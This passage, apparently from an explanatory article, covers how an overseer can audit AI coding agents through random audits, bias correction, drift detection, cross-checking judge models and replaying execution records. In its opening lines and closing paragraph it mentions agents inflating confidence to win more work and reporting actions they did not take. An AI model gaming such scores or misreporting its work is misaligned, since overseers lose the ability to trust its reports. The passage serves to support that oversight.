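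Wang warns that models could also learn to game the scores of the software that decides which work to defer, if developers use those scores in production. An agent that gets more work when it reports high confidence has an incentive to report it, so the overseer needs evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's reports.

### What an overseer should measure

The most important evidence comes from checking randomly chosen work, including work the agent was sure about. Checking only selected cases gives a wrong estimate of the agent's bias. For example, the agent whose reports are randomly 0.2 too high or too low has no bias, but a reviewer who checked only its most confident work would find overconfidence, and one who checked only its least confident work would find underconfidence.

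A random audit can also correct a total. Suppose an agent reports a probability of success for each of 1,000 tasks, and these add up to 700 expected successes. An audit of 100 tasks shows that the reports are 20 percentage points too high on average, which gives a corrected total of 500. If the tasks have true success rates of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% in equal numbers, and every report is 20 percentage points too high, this estimate has a standard error of about 45 tasks. Ignoring the reports and multiplying the audited success rate by 1,000 would give a standard error of 50. The reports therefore add as much precision as auditing 25 more tasks would, though they would add none if they gave every task the same probability.

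Audits have to continue after the first correction because the bias can change. In the same example, detecting a 10-point change in the bias four times out of five would take about 160 audited tasks, even if the old bias were known exactly. A small team could easily use an outdated correction for months without noticing. A sensible precaution is to stop using the old correction whenever the model, prompt or tools change, and to review more work until there is enough evidence for a new one.

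The overseer should record signed errors separately for each level of difficulty, because opposite errors on hard and easy tasks can cancel out in the average until the mix of tasks shifts. The overseer should measure difficulty using something other than the audited outcomes, such as the size of the change or other models' success rates.

Repeating questions takes little effort because no one has to check the work. The overseer can ask about the same patch several times in fresh sessions and measure how much the answers vary. When the overseer picks the best of several attempts, it also helps to score the winner again and record only the new score. In the example with ten equal attempts, the winning score averaged 0.75, although the true quality was 0.60. If all of the noise varied from run to run, the second score would average 0.60. If it stayed at 0.75, the error would be a persistent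 misreading that only an outside check could reveal. Hu and Tang recommend a similar step for self-improving systems. Testing the original and final instructions on 64 new questions removed the average bias from the reported gain, though a single estimate was still typically off by about 6 points.

An audit of checks that use several models should include work on which the models agreed. Kim and colleagues advise measuring each combination of model and judge against known answers, since a judge's errors depend on which model's work it is marking. Where there are no known answers, Gorbett and colleagues suggest asking about a claim and its opposite separately. If two models both accept "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72", they must share an error. For code, one could ask in separate sessions whether a patch meets a requirement and whether it violates that requirement. This method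 gives only a minimum count of shared errors, because two models that both accept the false claim and reject the true one share an error without contradicting themselves.

Execution records can settle many claims without relying on any model's judgment. For every final report, software can check whether the agent opened the files the report mentions and whether it ran the tests after its last edit. Replaying the commands in a clean environment, as Luo and colleagues did, can also show whether the reported result is reproducible. These checks catch false statements about what happened, but they don't catch tests based on the same misreading of the issue as the patch, a risk that *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) also points out. Some of the randomly chosen work therefore needs tests written by someone who hasn't seen the agent's solution.
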